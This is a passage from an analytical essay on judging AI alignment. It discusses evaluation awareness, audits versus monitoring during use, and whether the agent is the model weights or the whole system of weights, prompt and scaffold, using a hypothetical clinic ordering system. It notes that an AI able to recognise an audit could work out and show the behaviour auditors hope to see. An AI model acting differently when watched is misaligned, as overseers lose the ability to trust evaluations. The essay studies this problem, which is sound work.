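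This is a practical problem for current systems. Wang and colleagues note that recent models show high levels of evaluation awareness, meaning they often recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, but testers can't assume that it does.

Wang and colleagues argue that their results are less vulnerable because the models had to do the tasks they chose and there was no obviously right answer. That seems reasonable for a choice between sorting words and inventing metaphors. The argument wouldn't apply to the clinic, because any AI that can recognise an audit can also work out which order the auditor hopes to see.

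Monitoring a system in ordinary use avoids some of the difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists monitoring during use and investigating incidents alongside audits before deployment. But monitoring doesn't change the conditions the system runs under, so it can't show what the clinic's AI would do if the audits stopped.

### Weights, prompt or scaffold

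The definitions also assume that it is clear which system is the agent. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't act by themselves. The system that acts also includes a prompt, which may give the model a role and instructions, and a scaffold, the software that provides tools and memory and limits what the model may do.

The weights are arguably the agent. In several of the preference experiments, researchers asked each question in a new session with no memory of the others, so any consistency between the answers must come from the weights and the shared wording of the prompt. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, was also enough to change a model's attitude to risk.

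But the prompt and the scaffold also affect a model's behaviour. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" changed the quality of its work more than offering it a preferred outcome did. Wang and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's behaviour largely follows the persona it is imitating. When they let their 20 models write about anything, 84% of the essays were contemplative, and many were about memory or attention. When they instead offered free time with a terminal and web access, the models chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

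Suppose the supplier and the clinic use the same model. The supplier's prompt tells it to recommend products with a high supplier score, and the clinic's prompt tells it to keep patients well. The weights are identical, but one system may order C and the other A. The manager should therefore ask whether the combination of model, prompt and tools that places her orders is aligned with her, rather than whether the weights are, because only the combination has a policy. However, every new prompt, tool or model version may create a different agent, and her evidence about the old one may not apply.

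The manager could test how much evidence carries over. Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as one agent if a simpler model with a single goal still predicts the group's behaviour after interventions. She could vary the prompt and the tools in the same way and check whether one utility function predicts the orders before and after each change. If it does, she can treat all the versions as one agent, but if each version needs its own utility function, she has to judge the alignment of each one separately.
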